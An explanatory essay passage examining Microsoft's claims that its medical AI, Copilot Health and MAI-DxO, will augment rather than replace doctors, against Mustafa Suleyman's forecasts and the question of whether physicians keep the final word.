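Microsoft consistently says its medical AI is meant to help. Gross and colleagues write that Copilot Health "doesn't replace your doctor", and Medical Economics, covering the 2025 results, reported that the company wanted MAI-DxO to augment physicians. Suleyman goes further in his forecasts. He thinks AI could match doctors within a few years, according to Spider's Web, and when the Mayo project began, he told Mayo Clinic that "frontier medical intelligence is around the corner".

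These statements are consistent if they refer to different things. An AI could match doctors at diagnosis and still be unable to set a bone or tell a family that treatment has failed. The statements may also refer to different times. Suleyman told TechCrunch that over the next few years Microsoft wants leading products for clinical decision support, meaning tools for doctors.

They are harder to reconcile with the October definition, which covers reasoning and also coordination, such as deciding who sees the patient, which test comes next and when to change the treatment. If an AI did all of that better than people, accuracy would no longer be a reason to let doctors overrule it, except where they had information it lacked. Hospitals might still want doctors to have the final word, so that someone is accountable and patients can refuse a machine's judgement. Those are good reasons, but Microsoft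 hasn't said whether it would keep doctors in charge for those reasons once its AI performed better without them.

The shortage of medical expertise that King described makes the question of replacement less pressing for now, because AI can take over a lot of work before any doctor runs out of patients. It also means that replacement may begin with consumers, whatever happens in hospitals. Gross and colleagues mention long waits and uneven access as reasons people look for health advice online, and Medical Economics reported that AI could help patients manage routine conditions themselves. For someone who uses Copilot Health because they can't get an appointment for two months, it is already doing part of a doctor's job rather than preparing them for a visit.
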